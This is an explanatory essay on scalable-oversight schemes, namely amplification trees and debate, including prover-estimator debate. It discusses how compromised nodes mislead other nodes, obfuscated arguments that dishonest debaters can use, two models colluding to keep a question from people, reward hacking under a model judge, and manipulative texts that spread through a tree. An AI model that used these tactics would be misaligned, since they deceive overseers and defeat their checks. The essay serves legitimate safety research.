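When the check catches 80% of wrong answers (c = 80%), it reduces the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 5% to 1.1%. More than half of the answers it rejects are right. This happens even with a low false-alarm rate, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one.

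The check is nearly useless against the adversary, and the parents may not detect this. The only sign available to them is that they now reject 115 answers instead of 175, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement in their children's answers.

False alarms are also a problem. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which is about checking a model's reasoning step by step, distinguishes accepting a wrong step, which can lead to a wrong output, from rejecting a right one, which can lead to an unnecessary "I don't know". A parent with ten correct children has a 40% chance of rejecting at least one. If every parent gave up when that happened, a large tree would hardly ever produce an answer.

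A parent that rejects an answer would naturally ask again. If each attempt has the same 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then asking until an answer passes leaves 1.1% of accepted answers wrong and takes only about 10% more work.

Asking again doesn't help if the child gets the same questions wrong every time. Suppose a child always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and each check independently has an 80% chance of catching the error. A parent that keeps asking until an answer passes will eventually accept a wrong answer to every one of those questions, after five attempts on average, so the error rate is still 5%. The parent would do better to stop after a few rejections and report that it has no answer, or to reword the question. Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild form of this in one of their million moves, which took 18 rounds of voting to settle, and they suggest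 rewording the prompt to break such patterns.

Checks on range and plausibility mostly miss small errors. These matter little when the parent averages its children's numbers, but reporting 38 t for girders that can bear 32 t is enough to reopen the bridge. An adversary would choose an error like that, so multiplying an average 1 − c by an average m could badly understate how often the attack succeeds.

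### Every step is valid and the root is wrong

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small ones. One form of the hypothesis is that for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree that a human can verify piece by piece. The human can verify the answer at each leaf directly, and can verify that the answer at every other node is correct *if its sub-answers are correct*. When both conditions hold throughout the tree, the root must be correct, because correct leaves make their parents correct, and so on up to the root.

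A parent checks only whether its own answer would follow if its sub-answers were correct. Suppose a node answering a question about a girder asks a child about rust, and the child asks a leaf for the latest survey in the file. The leaf finds one from 1994 and overlooks one from 2019.

| Node | Its answer | Does it follow from the sub-answers? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | The latest survey is from 1994 | it has none | no |
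| Rust node | Little metal has gone | yes | no |
| Girder node | 44 t | yes | no |
| Root | Reopen | yes | no |

Three parents checked their own reasoning and correctly found no errors in it. The only faulty node is the leaf, and verifying its answer would have required searching the whole file.

A misunderstood question goes unnoticed in the same way. If the girder node interprets the root's question as being about the girders when new, checking each node's reasoning doesn't reveal that "strong" means different things at the two nodes.

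People also dispute how much the hypothesis implies. One objection is that some correct answers can't be supported by any argument. Perhaps Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, but no tree of questions could establish that now. A defender can reply that the correct answer is then "nobody can know", and that "correct" should mean what people would be justified in believing after plenty of thought. That seems fair, but the hypothesis still implies only that a good tree exists, possibly an enormous one, not that the tree that produced today's answer is good.

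*Debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, was partly meant to handle trees too large for anyone to read. Researchers hoped the debaters would lead the judge to the few steps that matter. *Debate update* describes an obstacle, the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can tell which step is wrong. *Debate update* also suggests that people may be able to trust a large argument only when they could find its flaws by checking steps at random. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks a thousand steps at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

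## Can a wrong final answer be traced to the node it came from?

Checking steps at random is a poor way to find one false step among a million. The search is much easier once somebody disputes the final answer, because there is then a disagreement to trace.

### Following a disagreement down the tree

Suppose two trained models each predict the tree's answer to any question. One of them predicts badly, and nobody knows which. If they disagree on the root question, a person can compare their answers to its subquestions, pick one on which they disagree, and repeat the comparison with that subquestion's own subquestions.

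In the bridge example, the search might go like this.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bridge reopen? | yes | no |
| How much can the girders bear? | 44 t | 32 t |
| How much can the deck bear? | 40 t | 40 t |
| How much can the piers bear? | 60 t | 60 t |
| What grade of steel are the girders? | mild steel | mild steel |
| How much of their metal has rusted away? | very little | about a quarter |
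| When was the latest survey in the file? | 1994 | 2019 |

A person can follow the disagreement from the root down through the answers about the girders and the rust to the answer about the survey. The person then looks in the file for a survey from 2019 and finds it, so Model 1 was wrong. Without the date from Model 2, the person would have had to read the whole file.

After the first comparison, the search compares at most b pairs of answers on each of d levels. For the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, with b = 10 and d = 6, that is at most 60 pairs. The models answer directly, so the search doesn't require running the tree.

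The search can also end higher up. If the models agree on every sub-answer but still draw different conclusions, the fault lies in how one of them combined the answers. If the models would ask different subquestions, a person can say which ones he or she would ask. When several sub-answers differ, some of the differences may not affect the conclusion, and swapping the sub-answers one at a time shows which branch to follow. If Model 1 had also put the piers at 90 t, swapping in Model 2's figure of 60 t would have left its conclusion at "reopen", but swapping in Model 2's girder figure would have changed it to "keep closed".

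The method finds only disagreements that reach the root. If the models give different answers about the piers but both answer "keep closed" at the root because of the girders, nobody has a reason to look for the disagreement. The method also fails if both models make the same mistake, as two models with the same training might.

Every question in the tree must also be safe to ask a person. If a node went wrong because it read a manipulative text, tracing the error may lead a person to that text.

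### Training a model to point at the error

One proposed version of amplification trains an *adversary*, a model that predicts which answers are likely to be wrong, instead of relying on a second model that disagrees. A person splits a question into two subquestions, the main model answers both, and the adversary scores the answers. The procedure accepts the less suspicious answer and works out the other by splitting its subquestion in the same way. The person then combines the two results. Training teaches the main model to give the improved answer directly and the adversary to predict how far off the main model was.

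This saves human effort, because people spend their time on the questions where the model most needs help. A reader of the proposal suggested expanding neither, one or both of the subquestions, depending on how highly the adversary rates the answers.

The adversary can also help trace an error after the tree has finished. A tree that splits every question in two needs 20 levels to reach a million leaves, so a perfect adversary could lead a person from the root to a faulty leaf in 20 choices. An adversary that picked the right branch 90% of the time would get all 20 choices right only about 12% of the time.

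According to the proposal, the method may break down if either model becomes much stronger than the other. Two models with goals of their own might also cooperate to keep a particular question away from people, and some errors may be too well hidden for any adversary to find.

### One path through an argument

In debate, an opponent chooses which path to follow down the tree. Alice, who defends "reopen", claims that the girders can bear 44 t, the deck 40 t and the piers 60 t. Bob challenges the figure for the girders. Alice supports it with claims about the steel and the rust, and Bob challenges the one about rust. They continue until they reach a claim that a human judge can check, such as the date of the latest survey. The judge rules only on that claim, and whoever is right about it wins.

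The judge sees only a tiny part of the argument, and seeing all of it may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. A proof also gave reason for optimism by showing that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose full argument is exponentially long. But the proof assumes that the debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work out which of Alice's claims is false.

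### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose Bob knows the bridge is too weak because it sagged badly under a test lorry. Alice defends "reopen" by claiming that the serious rust affects only the outer girders and that, if so, the bridge can bear 37.5 t. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which from the lorry test. If he challenges the first, Alice splits it into two further claims of the same kind.

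Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. According to *Debate update*, which describes these obfuscated arguments, she only has to keep choosing claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is false. In a version that uses formal logic, exactly one claim at each level is false, however many times she does this. After 20 rounds, there are about a million claims at the bottom of the tree, and Bob can only guess which one is false.

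Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. Nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of 600 digits, but fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claim that no range contains one. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to show which range contains a factor.

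The search with two models fails here as well. Suppose Model 1 answers that the number is prime, and Model 2 has run the test and answers that it isn't. For each of the thousand ranges, both models would answer that it almost certainly contains no factor. They disagree at the root but agree on everything below it, so the search has no disagreement to follow down the tree.

A judge who rejects every long argument in which a single flaw would be fatal will also reject many honest arguments, because they have the same form. A dishonest Bob can say that a sound proof must contain a mistake he can't locate, which is just what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated one. In the example with prime numbers, an honest debater might persuade the judge that the proof behind the fast test is much easier to check than the search for factors. In other cases, the difference may rest on an expert's sense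 that one approach to a problem is messier than another, which is hard to defend in a debate.

Christiano and another researcher, Beth Barnes, found the problem while testing debate with people. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

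At first, dishonest debaters used many simpler tricks. Some avoided precise answers, so the team required each side to state its claims and objections explicitly. Others made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the team let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. With an AI debater, a saved copy could take the teammate's place.

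None of the changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as the team could tell, one could be built for every physics problem they were studying. Honest arguments were unwieldy too. In one pair of honest argument trees, each tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater. *Debate update* gives examples of obfuscated arguments, which show that people can build them, but it doesn't report how often dishonest debaters win with them. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

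A reply in the discussion below *Debate update* extends the problem to amplification. A parent may split its question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the tree may then give a wrong answer. Sometimes the only way to distinguish this tree from one that splits its question well and gets the right answer is to unpack the entire tree.

### Making the accuser point to the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate that Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice is now the *prover*, who makes the argument, and Bob is the *estimator*, who only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate has five steps.

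1. Alice answers the root question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subquestions.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subquestions. Together these imply a probability for the question above. If it differs from the one he gave earlier, Alice on average wins the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
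4. Alice picks a subquestion, and the debate continues there from step 2.
5. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

If Bob gives the bridge a 90% chance of being safe to reopen, but his estimates for the three parts imply only 40%, Alice can win 50 points if she said 90% was too high. The stakes grow by a fixed factor at each level, so when Bob's estimates have to agree with the facts, an honest Alice can recover whatever she lost near the root.

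Suppose Alice obfuscates by claiming, for each of ten ranges, that a number has no factor in that range. One range does contain a factor, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a range blindly and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she gains 10 points, and the tenth time she loses 90. She gains nothing on average, so Bob's ignorance doesn't hurt him as long as Alice is equally ignorant.

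Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, in which K is the factor by which the stakes grow. First, if Alice is honest, can answer all the subquestions she raises, and makes a *stable* argument (a condition explained below), she earns at least 1/K^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about 1/K^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. If Alice trains against opponents that good, she earns the most by answering correctly.

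The second result has three limitations. It concerns Alice's average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right outcome in every debate. The bound on Bob's computing effort contains a factor of 2^(3b), where b is the number of subquestions per node. This factor is 512 for three subquestions and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training would find it.

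### How delicate can an argument be?

An argument is stable if tiny changes in its sub-claims do not change its conclusion. Suppose errors occur in the sub-answers at random, in any pattern, but each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most x. The argument is stable with factor K if the parent's answer is then wrong with probability at most Kx. The smallest such K depends on the rule for combining answers and on the true sub-answers.

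| Rule | True sub-answers | Smallest K |
|---|---|---|
| All of three must hold | all three hold | 3 |
| All of three must hold | exactly one fails | 1 |
| All of ten must hold | all ten hold | 10 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 say yes | about 4 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 say yes | 50 |

If a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true and an error makes one of them wrong at random, each claim is wrong only a tenth of the time, but the conclusion is always wrong. If a drug worked in 66 of 99 studies, however, 17 of those 66 results would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the errors would be much harder to hide.

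For the bridge, an honest "keep closed" has a K of 1 because it rests on a single weak part, while an honest "reopen" has a K of 3 because all three parts must be sound. Other all-clear answers, such as the claim that a large program has no serious bug, are delicate for the same reason, as are long mathematical proofs and narrow majorities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proof checkers for the mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence.

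Sometimes Alice can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. If a load test, an inspection and the repair records each indicate that the girders are sound, and any two are enough, K is only 1.5. The argument is good only if the three sources are independent, because an inspector who copied the repair records adds no new evidence.

If Alice is right but has only delicate arguments, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a limit on usefulness, not safety, since the second result holds whether or not the argument is stable. That is fair, but the method doesn't solve the original problem of telling sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, because it rejects both. The safety claim also assumes that the human judgements at the bottom are right. If people make predictable mistakes, Alice can steer the debate towards them.

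The definition of stability has already needed one repair, because an early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that the same three helped develop. Alice again splits her claim into subquestions, but now she also states an answer to each. Bob calculates K for her argument and wins immediately if K is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subquestion at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

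Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug and says that two-thirds do, when at most half do. She must then be wrongly counting at least a sixth of all the studies as support. If Bob picks at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of these. In general, a false claim leads to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/K at each level, so one run of the debate over d levels exposes Alice with probability at least 1/K^d. With K = 4 and six levels, that is 1 in 4,096, and about 12,000 runs would expose her 95% of the time. By comparison, a tree with 99 subquestions per node has more than 900 billion leaves at that depth.

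This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also no longer needs good estimates of the answers, because he can use the structure of the argument to decide where to look.

Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. Reliably detecting a false conclusion takes a number of judgements roughly proportional to K^d if the leaves all ask different questions and the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. When every claim in the tree must hold, K equals b, and K^d is the number of leaves. The search with two models needed only 60 comparisons because one model already had the right answer to every question along the path.

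### Trying it with language models

Several recent experiments support debate in general. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, once the judge was capable enough, debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained alone on maths problems, with a language model as its judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. But better answers on average don't show that debaters can deal with a flaw that neither of them can find.

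Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate. Two copies of the very small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, while larger models judged the claims. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to those judgements, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning. Guan and Hou report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behavior.

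Guan and Hou argue that model size is not the only cause, and that ordinary training may not reach the strategies the theory recommends. The theory gives some reason to worry about this, since it provides no method for finding a good Bob. But an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model can't separate that explanation from the simpler one that the model was too weak to debate. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability.

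## How can a compromised node corrupt the nodes above and below it?

Tracing and debate are both ways to find a false claim. A compromised node can also do harm beyond its own false claims, because the nodes below it have to read its questions and the node above it has to read its answer.

### Questions that mislead

Suppose the girder node has read the strange text in the inspection file and is now trying to get the bridge opened. It can mislead its children without persuading them to share that goal. It can put a false premise in a question, such as "Engineers replaced the rusted plates in 1995. How much metal has rusted since?" The rust node has no reason to doubt the repair, so its honest answer leaves out most of the damage. The girder node can also ask leading questions. If it asks for "the signs that the girders are in good condition", it will get a one-sided list, even if every item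 is true.

A compromised node can also copy the strange text into a subquestion, and the child that reads it may become compromised too. Let q be the chance that a compromised node compromises a given child this way. If the node has ten children and q is 0.3, it compromises three of them on average, and those three can do the same to their own children.

In a plain tree, corrupting the nodes below a compromised node adds little to the danger at the root. The girder node's descendants can affect the root only through the girder node's answer. If that node will report 44 t whatever answers it receives, compromising its descendants too does no further harm to the root.

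If the girder node is one of the root's ten children in the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, it has 111,110 descendants. The table shows what changes if the compromise spreads to all of them.

| Arrangement | Only the girder node is compromised | Its descendants are compromised too |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | the root reads one bad answer | the root reads one bad answer |
| Nodes share a notebook | one node can write false entries | 111,111 nodes can |
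| Every answer becomes training data | one example in about a million is bad | one example in ten is bad |

The number of compromised nodes is therefore a poor measure of danger in a plain tree. One compromised node just below the root can do more harm than 100,000 below an honest node that rejects their answers.

A compromised node can make its false answer more convincing even if all its children are honest. It can ask them what a good inspection report looks like and what objections an engineer would raise, then use their true answers to write a false report.

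### Where honest children could have helped

Misleading questions do more harm when the node asking them is honest but mistaken, because it would have listened to a correction. Suppose the girder node wrongly assumes that there is little rust and asks three children questions that rely on this. If each child independently has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake and objecting, at least one objects 66% of the time. If the girder node presents its assumption as settled fact and each child's chance drops to 10%, at least one objects only 27% of the time.

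A node that has begun to accept a manipulative text may still be open to correction. It might sensibly show the text to three children and ask whether the argument is sound, and it may recover if one of them finds a flaw. But the children are copies of the node, so the argument will probably work on them too, and the node will then treat their agreement as confirmation.

An honest parent can also carry an error from one child to another. Suppose the girder node's answer includes the false claim that engineers replaced all the steel in 1958. The root then asks the deck node, "How strong is the deck, given that its steel dates from 1958?" The deck node works from the wrong date and overstates the deck's strength. Two of the root's three figures are now wrong, although the root and the deck node were both honest. The root could prevent this by sending out all its questions before reading any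 answers, but then it couldn't use one child's answer to ask another child a better question.

### A notebook that every node can read

A designer might save work by giving the nodes a shared notebook. Suppose the nodes for the girders, the deck and the piers all need to know how fast steel rusts in the local air. If they look it up separately and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, there is a 14% chance that at least one figure is wrong. All three are wrong only about once in 8,000 times, so an error will usually show up as a disagreement if somebody compares the figures.

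With a shared notebook, the first node to look up the figure writes it down and the others copy it. The chance of an error falls to 5%, but any error now affects all three answers, so comparing them won't reveal it.

A compromised node can use the notebook to bypass its parent. It can write its manipulative text on the page about rust, where nodes in every branch may read it. Its descendants can write there too, so it now matters whether they are compromised. The pointers in strong HCH have a similar effect on a smaller scale, since they let a compromised node's messages reach another branch before its parent can reject them.

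### Teaching the next model

A compromised node's answers can also bypass its parent through distillation. If the designer trains the next model on the answers from every node, the training data will include those from the whole compromised branch, even if the root rejects the girder node's answer of 44 t.

The damage depends partly on whether the bad answers follow a pattern. If people occasionally ignore their instructions at random, a model can treat the bad answers as noise and learn from the rest. But if they ignore their instructions whenever a certain type of question comes up, the model learns to answer such questions that way. A text that reliably compromises its readers produces this kind of pattern in the data. The next model might then behave like a compromised node whenever a similar question comes up, in any branch, without ever reading the text.

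Training could also introduce a flaw the model didn't already have. The model learns to predict what a person will write after reading the model's own earlier answers. Suppose one of those answers is so vague that nearly everyone gives up and writes "more study needed". That reply is easy to predict, so vague answers improve the model's score, and training may encourage them. Including many examples from people who worked without the model would reduce this incentive, but collecting them would take a lot of human time.

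### Answers that change the reader

In a plain tree, corruption is more dangerous when it spreads up than when it spreads down, because each step up brings it closer to the root. The most serious case is an answer that compromises the node that reads it, for example by convincing the root that the bridge must open at any cost.

Limiting the length of messages is not a complete defence, because a short answer may be enough to start this process. It is hard to change the parent's world-view in 280 characters, but the answer only has to make the parent ask the next question. For example, a compromised node could answer, "The girders bear 44 t, but first find out why the last inspector resigned." The parent then gives that question to a new, honest node, which finds more of the same material and reports it.

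A compromised node can also corrupt its parent more easily because both are copies of the same person. An argument that worked on the child has a good chance of working on the parent, and the child knows what its parent finds persuasive.

### What could compromise a careful person?

No one has found a text that reliably does this to careful, well-informed people, so the case for worrying about one is based on examples and informed guesses.

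Ideological arguments are the most familiar example of text that can compromise some readers. Political manifestos have led people to abandon their earlier goals, recruit others and suppress competing ideas. But the designers of a tree would choose somebody who doesn't easily fall for ideologies, and warn that person about arguments that try to change their values. In practice, the "person" may also be a team with rules and outside advisers, which is probably harder to persuade.

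Choosing a sensible person as the node gives less protection against a credible threat. Suppose a node uses a theorem-proving program to check a plan for unforeseen consequences. The program returns a proof that somebody will simulate many copies of the node and torture them forever unless the node gives a particular answer. The node looks for a mistake in the proof and finds none. Even a calm and intelligent person might give in, because such a threat would be a good reason to comply. Nobody has yet encountered a convincing argument of this kind, which suggests that such arguments are rare among the ideas people have explored but doesn't show that none exist.

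The theorem prover is one example of the danger of searching far beyond the ideas that occur to people. A program could search every possible 280-character string. Nearly all are gibberish, but a few might change a reader's goals, perhaps without making any sense, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. Nothing about how human brains evolved guarantees that they can withstand every possible input.

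By one informal estimate, 100 million randomly chosen questions would probably include none that could compromise a careful, well-briefed person, but it would be unsafe to assume the same of 10^30 questions. The tree of 1,111,111 nodes is well under 100 million, while the ten-level tree, with 11 billion nodes, falls in the uncertain range between the two figures.

But the estimate covers only random questions, and even a little deliberate selection might find dangerous ones ten to a thousand times as often. A compromised node can select such questions for its children, much as a recruiter can choose books that are far more likely to convert a reader to an ideology than random library books. An outsider could also search for a dangerous question and hide it in an innocent-looking document for a node to read. Banning dangerous searches inside the tree wouldn't prevent this.

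A node might stop answering its question even if nobody manipulates it. If someone asked you for the capital of France and you knew that replying "42" would save the world, you would reply "42". A node that cares about the world and has enormous resources may often think it has something more important to say than the answer. Such a message could travel far up the tree, since every parent has the same values as the child.

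One reply is that a node with a small chemistry problem does the most good by solving it, because anything else only adds noise to the tree's work. This is convincing for most nodes, but less so for one that can write whatever it likes and believes its message will reach the root. Another reply is that designers should choose a person who will stick to what the user asked for, but some doubt that anyone would do so after the equivalent of thousands of years of reflection.

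### Selection among messages

A dangerous message can also reach the root without anyone intending it. Suppose each parent asks its ten children the same question and passes up the answer it finds most convincing. After six levels, the root receives the most convincing of a million answers. This works well as long as the most convincing answers are true. But among a million honest attempts, a few will be convincing for the wrong reasons, and choosing the most convincing answer at every level is a very effective way to select them.

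Christiano considers selection on a far larger scale in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*. As Rohin Shah summarises it in the Alignment Newsletter, selection among the ideas of 10^100 people should be much stronger than the selection that produced humans, so it could be quite dangerous. The worry is that some patterns of thought will spread because they are good at spreading, and that some may come to pursue their own goals.

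With ten children per node, a tree needs only 100 levels to contain 10^100 people, so an idea has about a hundred steps down and a hundred back up in which to change. Evolution has had vastly more generations than that. Picking the most convincing of many answers may be a more serious problem than the gradual refinement of one idea, because it doesn't need many generations.

A tree can also do harm when every step looks innocent. Suppose the mayor asks only whether the bridge is safe. The root might ask one child what the mayor wants, and another what to tell the mayor about the bridge to achieve that. Both children answer honestly, but the root now has a message chosen for its effect on the mayor.

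Christiano proposes using the tree to inspect its own work. The check, called a filter, takes the record of a computation as untrusted text, looks for the best argument that something is wrong with it, and decides whether that argument holds. The tree runs the filter three times and withholds the answer if at least two of the checks find a problem. The nodes that do the checking have their work checked in the same way.

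Suppose a computation turns malicious with probability ε, regardless of its input, and the larger computation needed for a check does so with probability kε. According to Shah, the chance that something malicious gets past the majority vote is then about k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, that chance is about one in ten billion.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a text that compromises nearly everyone who reads it, since the filter has to read it too. Christiano seems to hope that the malicious part of a computation will be small enough for a small filter to detect, and that the malicious process can't run inside a filter that small. Shah says he doesn't understand this part well and would like a more concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise when the people in the tree see only safe inputs. His request is reasonable, because selection for convincing answers explains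 how a tree could favour certain errors, but not how a pattern with its own goals would arise.

### Attractors

An *attractor* is a set of messages such that a node that reads one tends to write another from the same set. The set must be small compared with all possible messages, or the definition would be trivial. Very sad text could be an attractor if reading it makes people write more sad text. Careful reasoning could also be one if good answers encourage the reader to reason well, so attractors aren't always harmful.

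The idea comes from the mathematics of repeatedly applying a function, which exactly describes how first subquestions are produced down a tree of identical copies working under identical conditions. When a node receives a question x, it writes its first subquestion before it has seen any answers. That subquestion therefore depends only on x, and we can call it f(x). The child that receives f(x) writes f(f(x)) as its first subquestion, and so on down the tree.

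The tree can only produce an answer if this chain stops. A node with a question about malaria vaccines might ask a child about malaria drugs, and that child might ask its own child about malaria vaccines, and so on forever. A designer can cut off such loops, but an attractor can also affect a chain that stops. For example, each node might pass a sad question to the next until one asks no further questions.

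The answers on the way back up don't form a chain of this kind. A node's answer depends on its question and on the answers of all its children, so it has the form

a = g(x, a₁, …, a_b).

The answer "44 t" could lead one parent to write "reopen" and another to write "order more steel", because the two parents had different questions. Almost certainly, no small set of answers guarantees that a parent given an answer from the set will also reply with one from the set, whatever its question. Later subquestions are just as complicated, because a node writes them after reading some of the answers to earlier ones.

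A weaker definition can still cover answers. A *probable attractor* is a set of messages where a node that reads one message in the set has a high probability of writing another, given the variety of questions and other answers it might have. These attractors have a limited lifetime. If a pattern has a 90% chance of surviving each level, it has a 53% chance of surviving six levels and a 48% chance of surviving seven. If it has a 99% chance at each level, its overall chance of survival doesn't fall below half until the 69th level.

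A pattern could also last forever if it became more stable quickly enough. If the chance of losing it is 10% at the first level, 5% at the second, 2.5% at the third, and keeps halving, the pattern has an 81% chance of never disappearing. If the chance falls more slowly, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the pattern eventually dies out, although this may take an extremely long time. These figures apply to a single path. Whether the pattern spreads through a whole tree also depends on how many nodes each reader passes it to.

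Long-lived attractors probably look much less strange than the text in the inspection file. Suppose that text works only if nodes copy all 500 of its characters correctly, and that each character has a 99.9% chance of being copied correctly at each level. The text then survives one level 61% of the time and six levels about 5% of the time. Parent nodes also summarise and reword what they read, which would destroy the text much sooner.

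A pattern lasts only if readers' own habits tend to restore it when the wording changes a little. An exaggerated form of an ordinary human tendency would do this well, and caution is a plausible example. A node that reads "the girders may be sound, but further investigation would be prudent" may add its own warning, and so may its parent. If one node leaves the warning out, the next is likely to add another, because people naturally write such warnings. The root might end up with six levels of advice to investigate further and no answer about the bridge, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

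This makes attractors different from texts that an attacker has designed. Ordinary human reactions are enough to produce an attractor, though changing the instructions or the choice of person may be enough to remove it.

If a person answers every possible message while consulting a table that gives a reply to each one, the new replies form a second table, which can be consulted in the next round, and so on. When the length of messages is limited, there are only finitely many possible tables, so this process must eventually enter a cycle. But the number of tables is so large that this may never happen in practice, and the argument doesn't show whether the answers in the cycle are any good. A more useful question is which features of the answers a person reads tend to reappear in the answer they write.

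### Do human researchers have the same problem?

If a large tree of careful people would get stuck in a strange attractor, perhaps human research will too, since researchers also read earlier work, write something in response and pass it on. On this view, a good enough imitation of human researchers would find any solution they could find, so attractors are not an objection to the tree in particular.

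The nodes in a tree of copies all share one personality, so they may miss an odd habit that someone in a varied group would notice and correct. This could make attractors larger, longer-lived and stranger. The messages between nodes also contain far less than a person remembers from one day to the next, and each node is under pressure to produce an answer.

Most of this seems fixable, at least in principle. A tree could include many different people, possibly a whole research community, although including the whole world would also let in anyone who might want to sabotage it. Each person could work for longer, and the root question could ask for the most useful thoughts on a subject instead of a final answer. These changes are easier to make with perfect simulations of people than with a trained model that approximates them.

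Philosophical questions may remain difficult even then. If the person at the root starts with an unproductive way of thinking about a question, every copy does too. The root can ask its copies to look for arguments that would change its mind, but a wide search for persuasive arguments may mainly turn up attractors. Others suspect that infectious ideas get too much attention in this discussion, and that a huge tree would fail for the same ordinary reasons as a huge bureaucracy.

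### When a model reads its own mistakes

Some experimental evidence supports one simple pattern of this kind, in which mistakes lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned each of several common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

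The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns incorrect.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a clean history, got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes includes another mistake. If so, each mistake makes it harder for a model to recover, which is what a long-lived attractor requires.

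The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right, or because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns and so treat each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't prevent the effect. Asking them to check their answers didn't fully prevent it, but removing the earlier turns from the text helped.

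The task is artificial, although Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic tests, including one where a model shops on a website. They describe their results as observations about current models, which further training might change. The planted errors were only wrong sums, so the experiment doesn't show how models react to text written to persuade them. The errors also appeared as the model's own earlier replies. In a question-answering tree, a parent reads its child's answer as a message from another node, which may affect it less.

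The closest parallel in a tree is a single node that works through a long series of subquestions and can see all its earlier mistakes as it writes the next subquestion. Its children in a plain tree don't have this problem, because each starts with only its own question. A shared notebook weakens that protection, since a new node may begin by reading other nodes' mistakes.

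## When does corruption die out, and when does it take over?

A message that compromises its readers threatens a whole tree only if each reader passes it to enough others. Epidemiologists measure this kind of spread with the *reproduction number*, or R, the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, a hundred cases lead to about fifty, then twenty-five, and the outbreak soon ends.

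The simplest model behind R is a *branching process*. Each case produces a random number of new cases, independently of all the others, and each of those does the same. Starting from a single case, there are on average R^n new cases in the nth round. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole outbreak, including the first case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

### Spreading down through questions

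If a compromised node has b children and compromises each with probability q, it compromises R = bq children on average. With ten children and q = 0.05, R is 0.5 and the average outbreak is two nodes. At q = 0.09 the average is ten nodes, and at q = 0.099 it is a hundred. When bq is close to 1, a small error in estimating q therefore causes a large error in the predicted outbreak size.

These averages combine a few large outbreaks with many tiny ones. At q = 0.09, the first node compromises none of its children 39% of the time. A compromise can also die out by chance when R is above 1. In an infinitely deep tree, this would happen about two times in three at q = 0.12 and about once in thirty at q = 0.3.

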